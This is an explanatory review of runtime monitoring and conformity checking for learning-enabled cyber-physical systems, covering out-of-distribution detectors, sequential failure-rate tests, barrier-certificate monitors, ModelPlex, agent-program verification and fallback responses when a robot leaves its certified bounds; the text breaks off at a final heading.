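Engineers can specify how quickly an aircraft must correct its direction, but not how a neural network should interpret a camera image. A pedestrian may be far away, half hidden by a van or carrying a large umbrella, and no formula for pixel colours covers all such cases while excluding everything else. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and how they are arranged and move, not pixels. "Detect every pedestrian within 30 metres" is a clear requirement, but a monitor can check it only if it already has the pedestrians' locations, which would make the network unnecessary.

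Without a full specification, engineers look for signs that the network may be wrong. A monitor can check whether the input differs from the training data, how uncertain the network's output is, whether that output conflicts with other sensor readings, and how often tasks fail.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A network's results are less predictable on images unlike those it learned from. One way to recognise such images is with an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. Engineers set the limit for this error by measuring the errors on familiar images kept out of the training. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists several such detectors, with tests on airport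 images, driving data and an autonomous underwater vehicle. If the limit lets 99% of familiar images pass, a camera that takes ten images a second will still cause about 360 false alarms an hour, so the monitor should react only to a run of images flagged as unfamiliar.

An unfamiliar image may also be harmless. He and Schumann followed up the taxiing study in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), which examined a network trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. The simulated aircraft followed the centre line even better around noon, despite the different light. After 2 p.m. the aircraft's shadow interfered with the network, as in the first study, and the system effectively stopped working. A detector of unfamiliar images could have raised an alarm both around noon and after 2 p.m.

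He and Schumann measured when the system worked and wrote a rule that allows it to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The rule is easy to check, but it allows half an hour of operation after performance begins to drop. Time of day is also only a rough guide to the shadow, which depends on the season and the runway's direction as well.

Networks also misread familiar images. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a detector on street scenes from the same collection as its training images. The detector missed 35% of the people in clear daylight, though most of those scenes contained nothing that a check for unfamiliar images should flag.

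### Predicting the effect on the network

A more useful monitor would predict how much an unusual condition affects the network. Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *MoDALAS*, built one for a small rover that uses a neural network to detect people and objects on a construction site. They added simulated rain, dust and lens flare to images and measured how far the detector's recall (the share of objects it finds) fell. A second network learned from these results to predict the fall from the camera image alone. The rover's response depends on the prediction:

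| Predicted fall in recall | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Continue normally |
| 5% to 10% | Slow down and keep further from objects |
| 10% or more | Stop |

When a truck raises a cloud of dust, the rover slows down and returns to normal speed once the dust settles. If sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, the rover stops.

The categories measure the change from normal conditions, so they do not show whether normal performance is good enough. A detector that finds 65% of people in clear weather and 61% in light rain would count as barely affected. The limits should come from the safety case, which might require slower driving even in clear weather.

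Langford and colleagues demonstrated the design on a one-fifth-scale vehicle but did not report how often the second network's predictions are wrong. That network also lacks a full specification. It learned from three conditions that the researchers chose, so its predictions for smoke or snow may be unreliable.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Many networks give a confidence score with each answer, but the score can be high when the answer is wrong, as the tests of vision-language-action models showed. Engineers can get a second measure of uncertainty by comparing several answers from the same network or from different networks. This will reveal an unstable answer but not a mistake that the network makes every time.

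In He and Schumann's work, a monitor chooses between two networks for the taxiing aircraft according to the aircraft's position and the dirt on the camera lens. The first network is better overall but slightly inaccurate when the aircraft is left of the centre line. The second is better there and less sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the lens, but it makes large errors when the aircraft is far to the right. If neither is good enough, the monitor uses a fallback controller. Another rule limits how often the monitor may switch, because rapid switching could make the steering unstable.

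But as in the first study, the position comes from the networks' own estimates, so an error could make the monitor choose the wrong network. He and Schumann therefore add data from a satellite-navigation unit, although they do not treat that data as verified either. Their monitor also checks that the network's estimates neither freeze nor jump about, which does not require the correct position. They tested the design only in a simulator and give no detection rate.

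A second sensor helps most when it works differently from the first. Satellite navigation is unaffected by shadows, so it could reveal that the aircraft is drifting off the centre line, but not that the network has missed a truck on the runway. A laser scanner might detect the truck, but thick fog could cause both the scanner and the camera to wrongly indicate that the runway is clear.

### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

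Vision-language-action models produce movements directly, so a monitor may have no list of detected objects to compare with another sensor, but it can still examine the movements. *Sentinel*, a monitor presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent. A stalled robot may pass this check by repeating the same plan, so a vision-language model also uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a check on overlapping plans with a measure of how far the model's internal values are from those seen in training, so it can detect some failures in which the movements look consistent.

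In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured progress with fewer resources. They recorded the internal values of a model called π0.5 during 300 successful attempts at six simulated tasks, then used these values to fit a simple formula, the "progress probe", that estimates how much of a task remains. The monitor raises an alarm if the robot falls behind the average pace of successful attempts by more than a set limit. For example, if successful attempts take 20 seconds on average, 25% of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the robot is 35 percentage points behind.

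They compared the probe with other monitors on 600 attempts, half of which failed. The table gives the monitors' discrimination scores (guessing scores 0.5):

| What the monitor uses | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the camera image | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Uncertainty about the next movements | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Internal values, learned from successes and failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
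| Internal values, learned from successes only (progress probe) | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The image monitor did much worse on new tasks, probably because every image of a new task is somewhat unfamiliar, whether or not the robot succeeds. The two monitors that used internal values remained accurate.

Early detection was harder. With the limit set so that 5% of successful attempts caused a false alarm, the progress probe had detected 19% of failures halfway through the attempt, 54% at three-quarters and 64% by the end. The monitor that detected the most failures by the end found 77% of them, but it had found only 8% by halfway. An alarm at the end may stop the robot from starting its next task, but it comes too late to prevent damage during the attempt, such as a dropped glass.

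On a real robot arm, the probe's score for distinguishing normal moments from failures varied widely by task. It was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans change the image too little to affect the model's internal values. This does not explain why the probe scored 0.84 on pouring beans when they left that task out of its training. With ten failures per task, either score could be partly due to chance. They report an average of 0.78 for the six tasks, but the individual scores average 0.72.

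### Counting failures without too many false alarms

An operator can also count failed tasks without examining how the network works. Suppose a delivery robot's safety case allows a 1% failure rate, and the operator checks each batch of 100 tasks and raises an alarm if at least four have failed. If the true failure rate is 1% and failures are independent, each check has only a 1.8% chance of a false alarm. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 17% after ten batches and 60% after fifty. Checking the latest 100 tasks after every delivery would make a false alarm even more likely.

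A sequential test allows the operator to check after every task. The operator first chooses a failure rate that would clearly be unacceptable, such as 5%. The test keeps a score, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each task by the probability of the result at 5% divided by its probability at 1%:

after a failure: 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5

after a success: 0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96

The score rises when the results fit a 5% failure rate better than a 1% rate, and the test raises an alarm if it reaches 100. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

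0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 ÷ 0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays a fair game. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching €100. If the chance of getting there were 2%, the gambler would have at least €2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with €1. The chance is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. This result, known as Ville's inequality, means the test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

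The table shows how many successes the robot can have had when a new failure takes the score to 100:

| Failures | Score without any successes | Most successes for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | No alarm possible |
| 3 | 125 | 5 |
| 4 | 625 | 44 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 83 |

With four failures and 44 successes, the score is 625 × (0.95 ÷ 0.99)⁴⁴, or about 102. One more success would have kept it below 100.

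If the true failure rate rises to 5%, the test takes 110 to 150 tasks on average to raise an alarm. That delay may be acceptable for late parcels but not for collisions. A smaller rise may go unnoticed, because the score tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 2.5%. A robot that fails 2% of its tasks, twice the certified rate, might never set off the alarm. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping a separate score for each of several alternative failure rates, such as 2%, 5% and 20%, and averaging the scores. The average of several fair games is also fair, so the 1% limit still holds.

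A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 500 tasks at a 1% failure rate, the score will typically be about 0.000004. If the failure rate then rises to 5%, the score will take about 300 more tasks just to get back to 1. Restarting the test every month would avoid this, but each new test would have its own 1% chance of a false alarm.

### Learned barrier certificates

The same mathematics can show that a robot is likely to stay safe. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function, B, that gives each state of the robot, such as its position and speed, a number. Despite the name, it is not a certificate from an independent body. It must meet three conditions:

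- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. For example, if a robot arm starts in a state where B is 0.05, B must grow twentyfold before the arm can become unsafe, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

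Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a complex robot, so engineers may train a neural network to act as B. The third condition may then be false in states missing from the training data, or it may become false when the robot or its surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, designed a sequential test for this condition. (They are a different team from the one that studied robots' forecasts.) After each step, the monitor calculates the change in B, written δ, and multiplies its score by

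1 + λδ

The number λ sets how much the score changes, and the monitor must choose it before the step. If λ is 5 and B rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the multiplier is 1 + 5 × 0.03 = 1.15. As long as the third condition holds, the score does not rise on average, so an alarm threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run.

The monitor raises λ when B has been rising steadily and sets λ to zero when B has been falling. It gives less weight to older changes in B, so an earlier fall does not hide a recent rise.

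Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on simple simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. When the certificate was valid, the monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. They then made a valid certificate invalid by adding a disturbance a quarter of the way through each run. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% of them for a simpler monitor that tracked only how much B had grown since the start.

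In another test of the disturbed system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe. An alarm means only that the evidence contradicts the third condition, so the operator can no longer rely on the calculated safety limit.

The researchers also used the monitor to stop a robot arm driven by π0.5. They introduced six faults, such as reversing the arm's horizontal movements or pushing its hand with a constant force, and counted how often the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They varied how much evidence the monitor needed early in each run:

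| Monitor | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 83 |
| More evidence needed early | 10% | 65 |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 40 |
| Less evidence needed early | 27% | 19 |

The most sensitive version of the monitor prevented most of the unsafe runs and raised no alarms in the runs without faults. In some of the runs it missed, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping the arm did not help it complete more tasks. It completed 10 of 180 with the monitor, compared with 12 without it. After the researchers used the collected data to correct the model's movements, the arm completed 101. But correcting the model of a certified robot changes the robot again, so it may need a new assessment.

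### Different failure rates in different conditions

An overall failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness. A camera system may fail often in fog but still have a good average because most days are clear. CUBICS therefore divides the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy and night", and keeps a separate record for each. If a failure occurs when the system estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear air, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear-air record.

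For each situation, Herd and colleagues estimate the probability of success and the remaining uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, their standard settings give:

estimated success rate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The results for detecting people in street images were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
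|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall recall does not show the problem in fog. But the foggy images contained only 22 people, and under the model's assumptions there is a 95% probability that the true recall in fog is between 10% and 44%. Even 44% is well below the overall recall, so an operator would have good reason to keep the vehicle out of fog while engineers collect more data.

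Situations must be divided finely enough to separate good conditions from bad ones, but finer divisions leave fewer examples in each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which the vehicle would rarely or never meet. The detector encountered a truck on a foggy night only once and missed it. For that situation, the formula gives an estimated recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is mainly a reason to do more tests. Mistakes about the weather also matter, because a few clear-day successes wrongly recorded as fog could make a small record for fog look much better.

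CUBICS never discounts old results, so it reacts slowly to change. If the detector's recall in clear daylight fell from 65% to 50%, the estimate would still be 63% after another 500 people. A sequential test on recent results would detect the fall sooner. Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on simulated data and an existing set of labelled images, not on a vehicle in service.

### When the right answer comes late or never

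When a car is on the road, nobody marks the pedestrians its camera misses. If the car safely passes a person it didn't detect, its records may look the same as if nobody had been there. Some failures become obvious, such as a parcel left at the wrong house, but the customer may take days to complain. To find others, someone has to review recordings or compare them with data from a better sensor. Herd and colleagues suggest running a network in "shadow mode", where it processes real data without controlling the machine. Its errors are then harmless, but someone still has to identify them.

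Reviewing every delivery would be expensive, so an operator may check only a sample. If reviewers examine one delivery in ten, the sequential test will need between 1,100 and 1,500 deliveries, on average, to detect a failure rate of 5%. They should choose the deliveries at random. If they check only those that another monitor has flagged, they will overestimate the failure rate, and if they wait for complaints, they will underestimate it. For example, if the true failure rate is 5% but only half the failures are reported, the apparent rate is 2.5%. The score hardly grows at that rate, so the test may never raise an alarm.

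Delays can cause false alarms when failures are reported sooner than successes. Suppose a robot makes 400 deliveries a month and fails 1% of them, as its certificate allows. If customers report failures at once but the operator confirms successes only at the end of the month, the test may receive four failures before any successes. Its score will then be 625, far above the threshold, although nothing is wrong. The operator can prevent this by entering results in the order of the deliveries, but one unresolved delivery then holds up all the later ones. When a failure could injure someone, the operator cannot wait for the count and has to rely on faster but less certain signs, such as a disagreement between sensors.

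## How are self-models and task models checked for conformity?

A robot that monitors itself relies on its models, so a wrong model can lead it to approve a dangerous task. Conformity means agreement between a model and the real system, or between a plan and a requirement. Suppose that an inspection robot's self-model gives a stopping distance of 0.5 metres. Checking conformity then involves three separate questions:

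- Does the self-model match the machine? If the brakes have worn, the robot may really need 0.8 metres to stop.
- Does the decision-making program use its models correctly? A bug could make it ignore the stopping distance when it chooses a speed.
- Does the planned task meet the safety limits, given what the robot can do now? With worn brakes, a route in the task model that was safe last month may pass too close to a workbench.

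A robot can pass any two of these checks and fail the other one, and each check needs its own methods.

### Comparing a machine with its model

Many machines switch between a few modes and move continuously within each one. A hybrid automaton is a model that describes both. Lamrani (2020), in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a heating system, where x is the temperature:

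| Mode | Rate of change of x | When the mode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Heater off | −x | x falls to 70 |
| Heater on | 100 − x | x rises to 80 |

If time is in hours, the temperature under these equations takes about 8 minutes to fall from 80 to 70 and 24 minutes to rise again. The real system could deviate from the model by switching at the wrong moment, such as turning the heater on at 75. It could also switch correctly but warm up too slowly, perhaps because the heater is failing or a window is open.

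Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method that derives runtime checks from a safety proof. Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller chooses the flow, f, in litres per second, and chooses again within ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres and contains x, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) ÷ ε

A negative flow drains the tank. The upper limit prevents the tank from overfilling before the controller's next decision, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the water level always stays between 0 and m. The proof covers every behavior the model permits, so the real machine conforms if it does nothing else. A controller that fills the tank at half the permitted rate conforms, but one that waits longer than ε seconds between decisions does not.

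Suppose that the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and that the controller runs at least every 2 seconds. The largest permitted inflow is (10 − 9) ÷ 2 = 0.5 litres a second. ModelPlex has three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Does the model permit this command? | It rejects an inflow of 0.8, which would bring the tank to 10.6 litres |
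| Model monitor | Does the model explain the change since the last reading? | After 2 seconds at 0.4, the tank should contain 9.8 litres |
| Prediction monitor | Will the tank stay safe if the real flow differs from the command by up to a stated amount? | If the flow could be 0.05 too high, it permits at most 0.45 |

A monitor for a physical system has to warn of a violation before it happens. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that software can often stop and recover after breaking a rule, but a physical machine can't undo what it has done. A monitor that only detects when a tank has overflowed is too late to prevent the spill. Similarly, a driverless car that must stay at least a foot from other cars has to monitor its stopping distance as well as the gap.

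In a simulation of the tank, the controller gave an unsafe command after 4 seconds. The controller monitor rejected it, and a fail-safe command drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected disturbance added 0.05 to the flow. All the commands were permitted, so the controller monitor did not react, but the model monitor detected the extra water at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the fail-safe command to keep the tank safe. A larger one might have caused an overflow before it was detected, because a model monitor can detect a physical deviation only after it has begun.

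The 2018 paper extends the method to inaccurate sensors and to motors or valves that don't do exactly what the controller commands. Suppose the tank's sensor may be off by up to 0.1 litres. It reads 9.0 litres, and the tank then fills at 0.4 litres per second for 2 seconds. The true level should be between 9.7 and 9.9 litres. A reading of 9.9 would be consistent with the model, because the true level could be 9.8, but a reading of 10.1 would not, because the true level would be at least 10.0.

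Like gradual wear, a slow leak through a faulty valve can go unnoticed from one reading to the next. If an extra 0.1 litres leaks through every 2 seconds, the error reaches a litre after ten cycles, so a monitor that also compares readings 20 seconds apart would detect it.

### Comparing behaviour in the field with the certificate

ModelPlex starts from a model written by engineers. *Toward Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled CPS (Student Abstract)* (Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, 2020) proposes a tool for regulators that instead learns a hybrid automaton from recordings of a machine in service and compares it with the specification the regulator approved. The comparison could reveal a feature that a manufacturer left out of its documents by mistake or on purpose. One of the paper's examples of concealment is the Volkswagen software that allowed cars to pass official emissions tests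 improperly.

The learning software first divides the recordings wherever the behaviour changes. It then groups similar changes, works out what triggers each kind, and fits equations to the behaviour in each mode. Lamrani tested it on the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that adjusts its doses using a glucose sensor, with three months of data from 60 people with type 1 diabetes.

The learned model matched the early data but not all the later data. Lamrani suspected that the pump periodically adjusted its own controller settings. The certification documents from the US Food and Drug Administration did not mention a self-tuning component, but Lamrani found one described in a patent the manufacturer held. If this explanation is correct, the pump changed controller settings that the approved specification described as fixed.

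The evidence for this explanation is limited. The patent gave few details, so Lamrani tried a range of possible adjustments until the model matched one user's data over about 200 minutes. Trying a range of adjustments makes a match easier to find, and Lamrani says the results need further investigation. The mismatch also does not show that the pump was unsafe.

The method also needed at least ten examples of each change of mode, so it could miss an emergency mode that the machine rarely uses. It can misclassify an outside influence as a new mode, as when an open window makes a heater seem weaker. A regulator would therefore have to investigate a mismatch before concluding that the machine had left its certified bounds.

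### Checking the decision-making program

An accurate self-model doesn't help if the program that reads it makes bad decisions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes how to check agent programs, such as those written in Gwendolen, the language Stringer used for the patrol robot. The tool AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) runs the actual program and explores every path it could take. Whenever new information could arrive from the sensors, the tool tries every possible combination.

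This approach changes what engineers have to prove. A safety requirement normally concerns the world:

□ ¬bad

This means that nothing bad ever happens (¬ means "not"). Dennis and colleagues replace it with a requirement about the agent's beliefs:

□ B ¬bad

The B means "the agent believes", so the agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. Engineers might prove, for example, that a patrol robot never chooses a path it believes is blocked. The program has a finite number of choices, but those choices usually have infinitely many effects in the world.

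The proof does not cover perception or physics. If the camera misses a barrier, the robot can drive into it without choosing a path it believes to be blocked. If the brakes are worn, the robot can correctly decide to stop and still hit the barrier. Engineers need separate evidence about the sensors and physical controls before concluding that the robot is safe.

Trying every combination also takes a lot of computing. Ten yes-or-no perceptions over three successive moments give more than a billion possible sequences, although many may lead to the same state. Engineers can exclude some sequences, such as those in which the robot is at two waypoints at once. But each exclusion assumes something about the sensors, and a faulty position sensor might report the robot at both waypoints.

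Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, say that AJPF's exploration takes a great deal of computation, which is a problem for a robot that needs to check repairs to its own plans. They developed a simpler kind of agent program that software can automatically convert into a probabilistic model. While operating, the robot can use this model to predict the results of its choices. Designers have to supply the probabilities of what the robot will perceive and whether its actions will succeed.

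### Checking the task against present capabilities

With those probabilities, a robot can check whether a task still meets its requirements. Suppose that an inspection route has four legs (stretches between stops), the robot completes each with probability 0.95, and the operator requires at least a 0.80 chance of completing the route. Then one leg becomes harder because a wheel slips on its ramp:

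| Situation | Calculation | Chance of completing the route | Meets 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assessed | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 | Yes |
| One leg falls to 0.80 | 0.95³ × 0.80 | 0.69 | No |
| One retry allowed on that leg | 0.95³ × 0.96 | 0.82 | Yes |

The 0.96 is the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, which is 1 − 0.20 × 0.20 if the attempts are independent. But if the ramp is wet, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The route meets the requirement only if the retry succeeds at least 67% of the time. If it succeeds half the time, the chance of completing the route is 0.77.

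The original margin was also small. If the true probability for each leg is 0.945 instead of 0.95, the route's probability falls just short of 0.80, and it would take thousands of trials to tell 0.945 from 0.95.

A retry can also make a robot more likely to finish but less safe. If each attempt at the ramp has a 1 in 1,000 risk of a collision, allowing a retry raises the risk on that leg to about 1.2 in 1,000, because the robot retries one time in five. The robot therefore has to check the collision limit separately from the 0.80 requirement.

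### ENTRUST and the underwater vehicle

Real tasks have loops, alternative routes and several requirements, so the calculation is rarely a simple multiplication. Probabilistic model checking handles these cases. Engineers describe the system as a set of states with probabilities or rates for moving between them, and a program calculates the probability of an outcome or an average, such as the average energy used.

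Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, built this kind of checking into a method called ENTRUST. One of their test systems was a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea, such as its temperature. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules to run its sensors. If several configurations met both requirements, it chose the one with the lowest cost:

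cost = energy used + 200 ÷ speed

The vehicle began at 2.8 metres a second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. At that speed, it covered 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds and took about 29 measurements, some of them inaccurate. Then sensor 3 dropped to one measurement a second, so the two sensors could take only about 18 measurements in 10 metres, too few even if all were accurate.

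ENTRUST put the new rate into its model and checked all 147 configurations, made up of seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds each. It switched sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off. The researchers also tested other faults and calculated what would have happened if the vehicle had kept its original configuration:

| Slow sensors | Accurate measurements per 10 metres without adaptation | Configuration chosen by ENTRUST |
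|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres a second |
| 2 | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 metres a second |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | Sensor 1 at 2.1 metres a second |

Every configuration in the last column met the required average of 20, but the vehicle could still collect fewer than that on a particular stretch. From time to time, the vehicle briefly switched its slow sensors back on to check whether they had recovered. Without these tests, its self-model would have continued to list them as slow.

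On a laptop, ENTRUST took less than 1.5 seconds to check all the configurations, or under 10 milliseconds each. If it found no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the vehicle had to stop. The vehicle's top speed was 5 metres a second, so it could travel at most about 10 metres before the decision. A car in traffic might not be able to wait that long, and stopping might not be safe.

The experiment shows that a machine can repeat this kind of check during a mission, at least when it has few options. But Calinescu and colleagues assumed that the vehicle worked correctly and that its requirements were right. Most of those requirements concerned data and energy, so a certified vehicle would also need to check the limits in its safety model.

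### What can run on board?

The computing time for probabilistic model checking grows exponentially with the size of the system. With six sensors and the same 21 speeds, the vehicle would have 1,323 configurations. Checking them all at 10 milliseconds each could take 13 seconds, and each check would take longer than 10 milliseconds because the system would be larger. Calinescu and colleagues consider ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In related work on a similar vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance often made choosing a configuration more than ten times faster.

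The other methods do most of their work before the machine enters service or after it has sent back its data:

| Method | Off the machine | On board |
|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | Prove that the model is safe and derive the monitors | Evaluate the monitors' formulas at every control cycle |
| Agent program checking with AJPF | Explore every path through the program | Usually nothing |
| ENTRUST | Verify the controller's logic and the rule for stopping | Check the possible configurations after a change |
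| Lamrani's comparison | Learn a model from the recordings and compare it with the specification | Record data |

In ModelPlex, the safety proof for a ground robot that avoids collisions took 3,350 steps, but the robot's controller monitor contains only 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. Model monitors, which also check the physics, can be much larger. For a system that keeps cars within speed limits, an older version of the software produced a controller monitor with 2,452 operations and a model monitor with 19,850. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) converted such monitors into verified programs and ran them on ordinary robot hardware.

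### Re-verifying only the part that changed

Engineers can save more time by checking only what has changed, if they have stated what each component assumes and guarantees. Suppose that a robot's brakes guarantee that it stops within 0.5 metres, and that the safety proof for its route planner relies on this. In Rushby's notation, where A stands for the assumptions about the floor and the load, G for the guarantee and R for the safety requirement:

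A, brakes ⊢ G

G, planner ⊢ R

If somebody replaces the brakes, engineers have to re-establish only the first line. If the new brakes still stop the robot within 0.5 metres, the proof for the planner remains valid. If the robot now needs 0.8 metres, G is false and they must recheck the planner with the new distance.

Dennis and colleagues use the same principle. If the agent program changes, engineers explore its paths again. If they learn more about the environment, they can keep the exploration results and redo only the reasoning that combines those results with facts about the environment. This works because the exploration relies on few assumptions about how the world behaves.

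Partial re-verification is sound only if the engineers have stated every way the components affect each other. For example, an update to the water tank's display might use so much computing power that the controller runs every 3 seconds instead of every 2. With 9 litres in the tank and an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, the level would reach 10.5 litres, even though nobody changed the code that controls the flow. The model monitor would detect the delay because it also checks the time between decisions.

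A similar error can occur on the inspection route. After the wheel starts slipping on the ramp, the robot can reuse the combined probability for the other three legs, 0.95³ or about 0.86, and multiply it by the new value for the ramp. But if a weak battery is causing the slip, the other three probabilities are also out of date.

Dividing a proof into parts does not always save time. Calinescu and colleagues chose not to divide the proof for their controller, because the parts specific to each application accounted for almost all the verification time. Dividing it would also have required them to work out what those parts assumed about the rest.

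### What if the model is wrong?

A basic objection to all these methods is that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) acknowledges. The reply is that observation can limit how far the machine departs from the model.

One way to ensure conformity is to make the model deliberately broad. A system's reachable set contains every output it could produce at a given moment. A model is "reachset-conformant" if its reachable set always contains that of the real machine. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the machine. Engineers then have to show that the model's reachable set contains no unsafe states, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing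 Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes.

A very broad model would contain almost any behaviour, including unsafe behaviour, so it could not be used to prove that a robot is safe. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) therefore looks for the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the measurements from a real robot. If a robot's measured stopping distances range from 0.46 to 0.53 metres, a model that allows 0.45 to 0.55 metres contains them all and can still be used to prove that the robot will not hit a wall 0.6 metres away.

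But engineers cannot observe everything a real machine might do, so they must use measurements in place of its true reachable set. If 300 independent test stops all fall within the model's range, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops under the same conditions would fall outside it. They would need about 3 billion tests, all within range, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. Tests on a dry floor would also provide little evidence about how the machine stops on a wet one.

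Runtime monitors add evidence about present conditions, but they cover only quantities in the model and cannot observe what happens between readings. Mitsch and Platzer's safety guarantee therefore requires a limit on how far the machine can deviate from its model.

That limit is another assumption, but it can be much easier to justify than the whole model. Suppose the water tank's inlet pipe is too narrow to deliver more than 1 litre a second. At most 2 litres can then enter between readings, whatever the controller or valve does. If the tank never contains more than 8 litres at a reading, it cannot overflow before the next one. This protection keeps a fifth of the tank's capacity in reserve. It also depends on the drain. If the inlet valve sticks open, a drain that removes 1 litre a second will stop the level from rising, unless the same fault has blocked the drain.

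## What should a system do when it leaves its certified bounds?

An autonomous system can respond to an alarm in several ways, from making a log entry to stopping altogether. Each response works only under certain conditions:

| Response | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Log an unusual reading | The machine can continue safely until somebody reads the log |
| Warn | Tell the operator that a sensor has slowed down | Someone receives the warning in time and can act on it |
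| Restrict | Lower the top speed or refuse some tasks | Evidence that the machine is safe within the narrower limits |
| Reconfigure | Switch to a spare sensor | A working spare and a certificate that covers its use |
| Hand over | Give control to a remote operator | A person who is ready and has enough time |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Let a simple controller brake | Enough space left for the fallback controller to work |
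| Stop | Halt and switch off the motors | A place and a posture in which stopping is safe |

The table lists responses from least to most intrusive, but a machine should not try them in that order. A robot about to hit someone has to brake at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends choosing a response based on the remaining safety margin and how severe the harm could be. Slight uncertainty may call only for a second look or a lower speed, whereas the loss of a critical sensor may require an immediate fallback. Engineers should decide in advance how the system will respond to each condition they monitor, how quickly it must do so, and who is responsible for resolving the problem.

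A system can often choose the right response without identifying the exact fault. Rushby gives the example of Faultfinder, a NASA program for diagnosing jet engines. An engine can fail in many ways, but only four responses are available: leaving it alone, running it at lower power, switching it off or setting off its fire extinguisher. Once all the remaining explanations call for the same response, there is no reason to wait for a more precise diagnosis.

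A restricted mode needs its own stated limits, and a monitor must be able to check them. For example, a robot that loses one of its cameras could be limited to 0.5 metres a second with no reversing, whereas "drive carefully" would be too vague to check. Reconfiguration can work even when the spare part runs the same software as the faulty one. Rushby suggests that the autopilot in the Boeing 777 incident could have switched to a different source of air data, because a second unit might not have had two faulty accelerometers.

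### When stopping or handing over is unsafe

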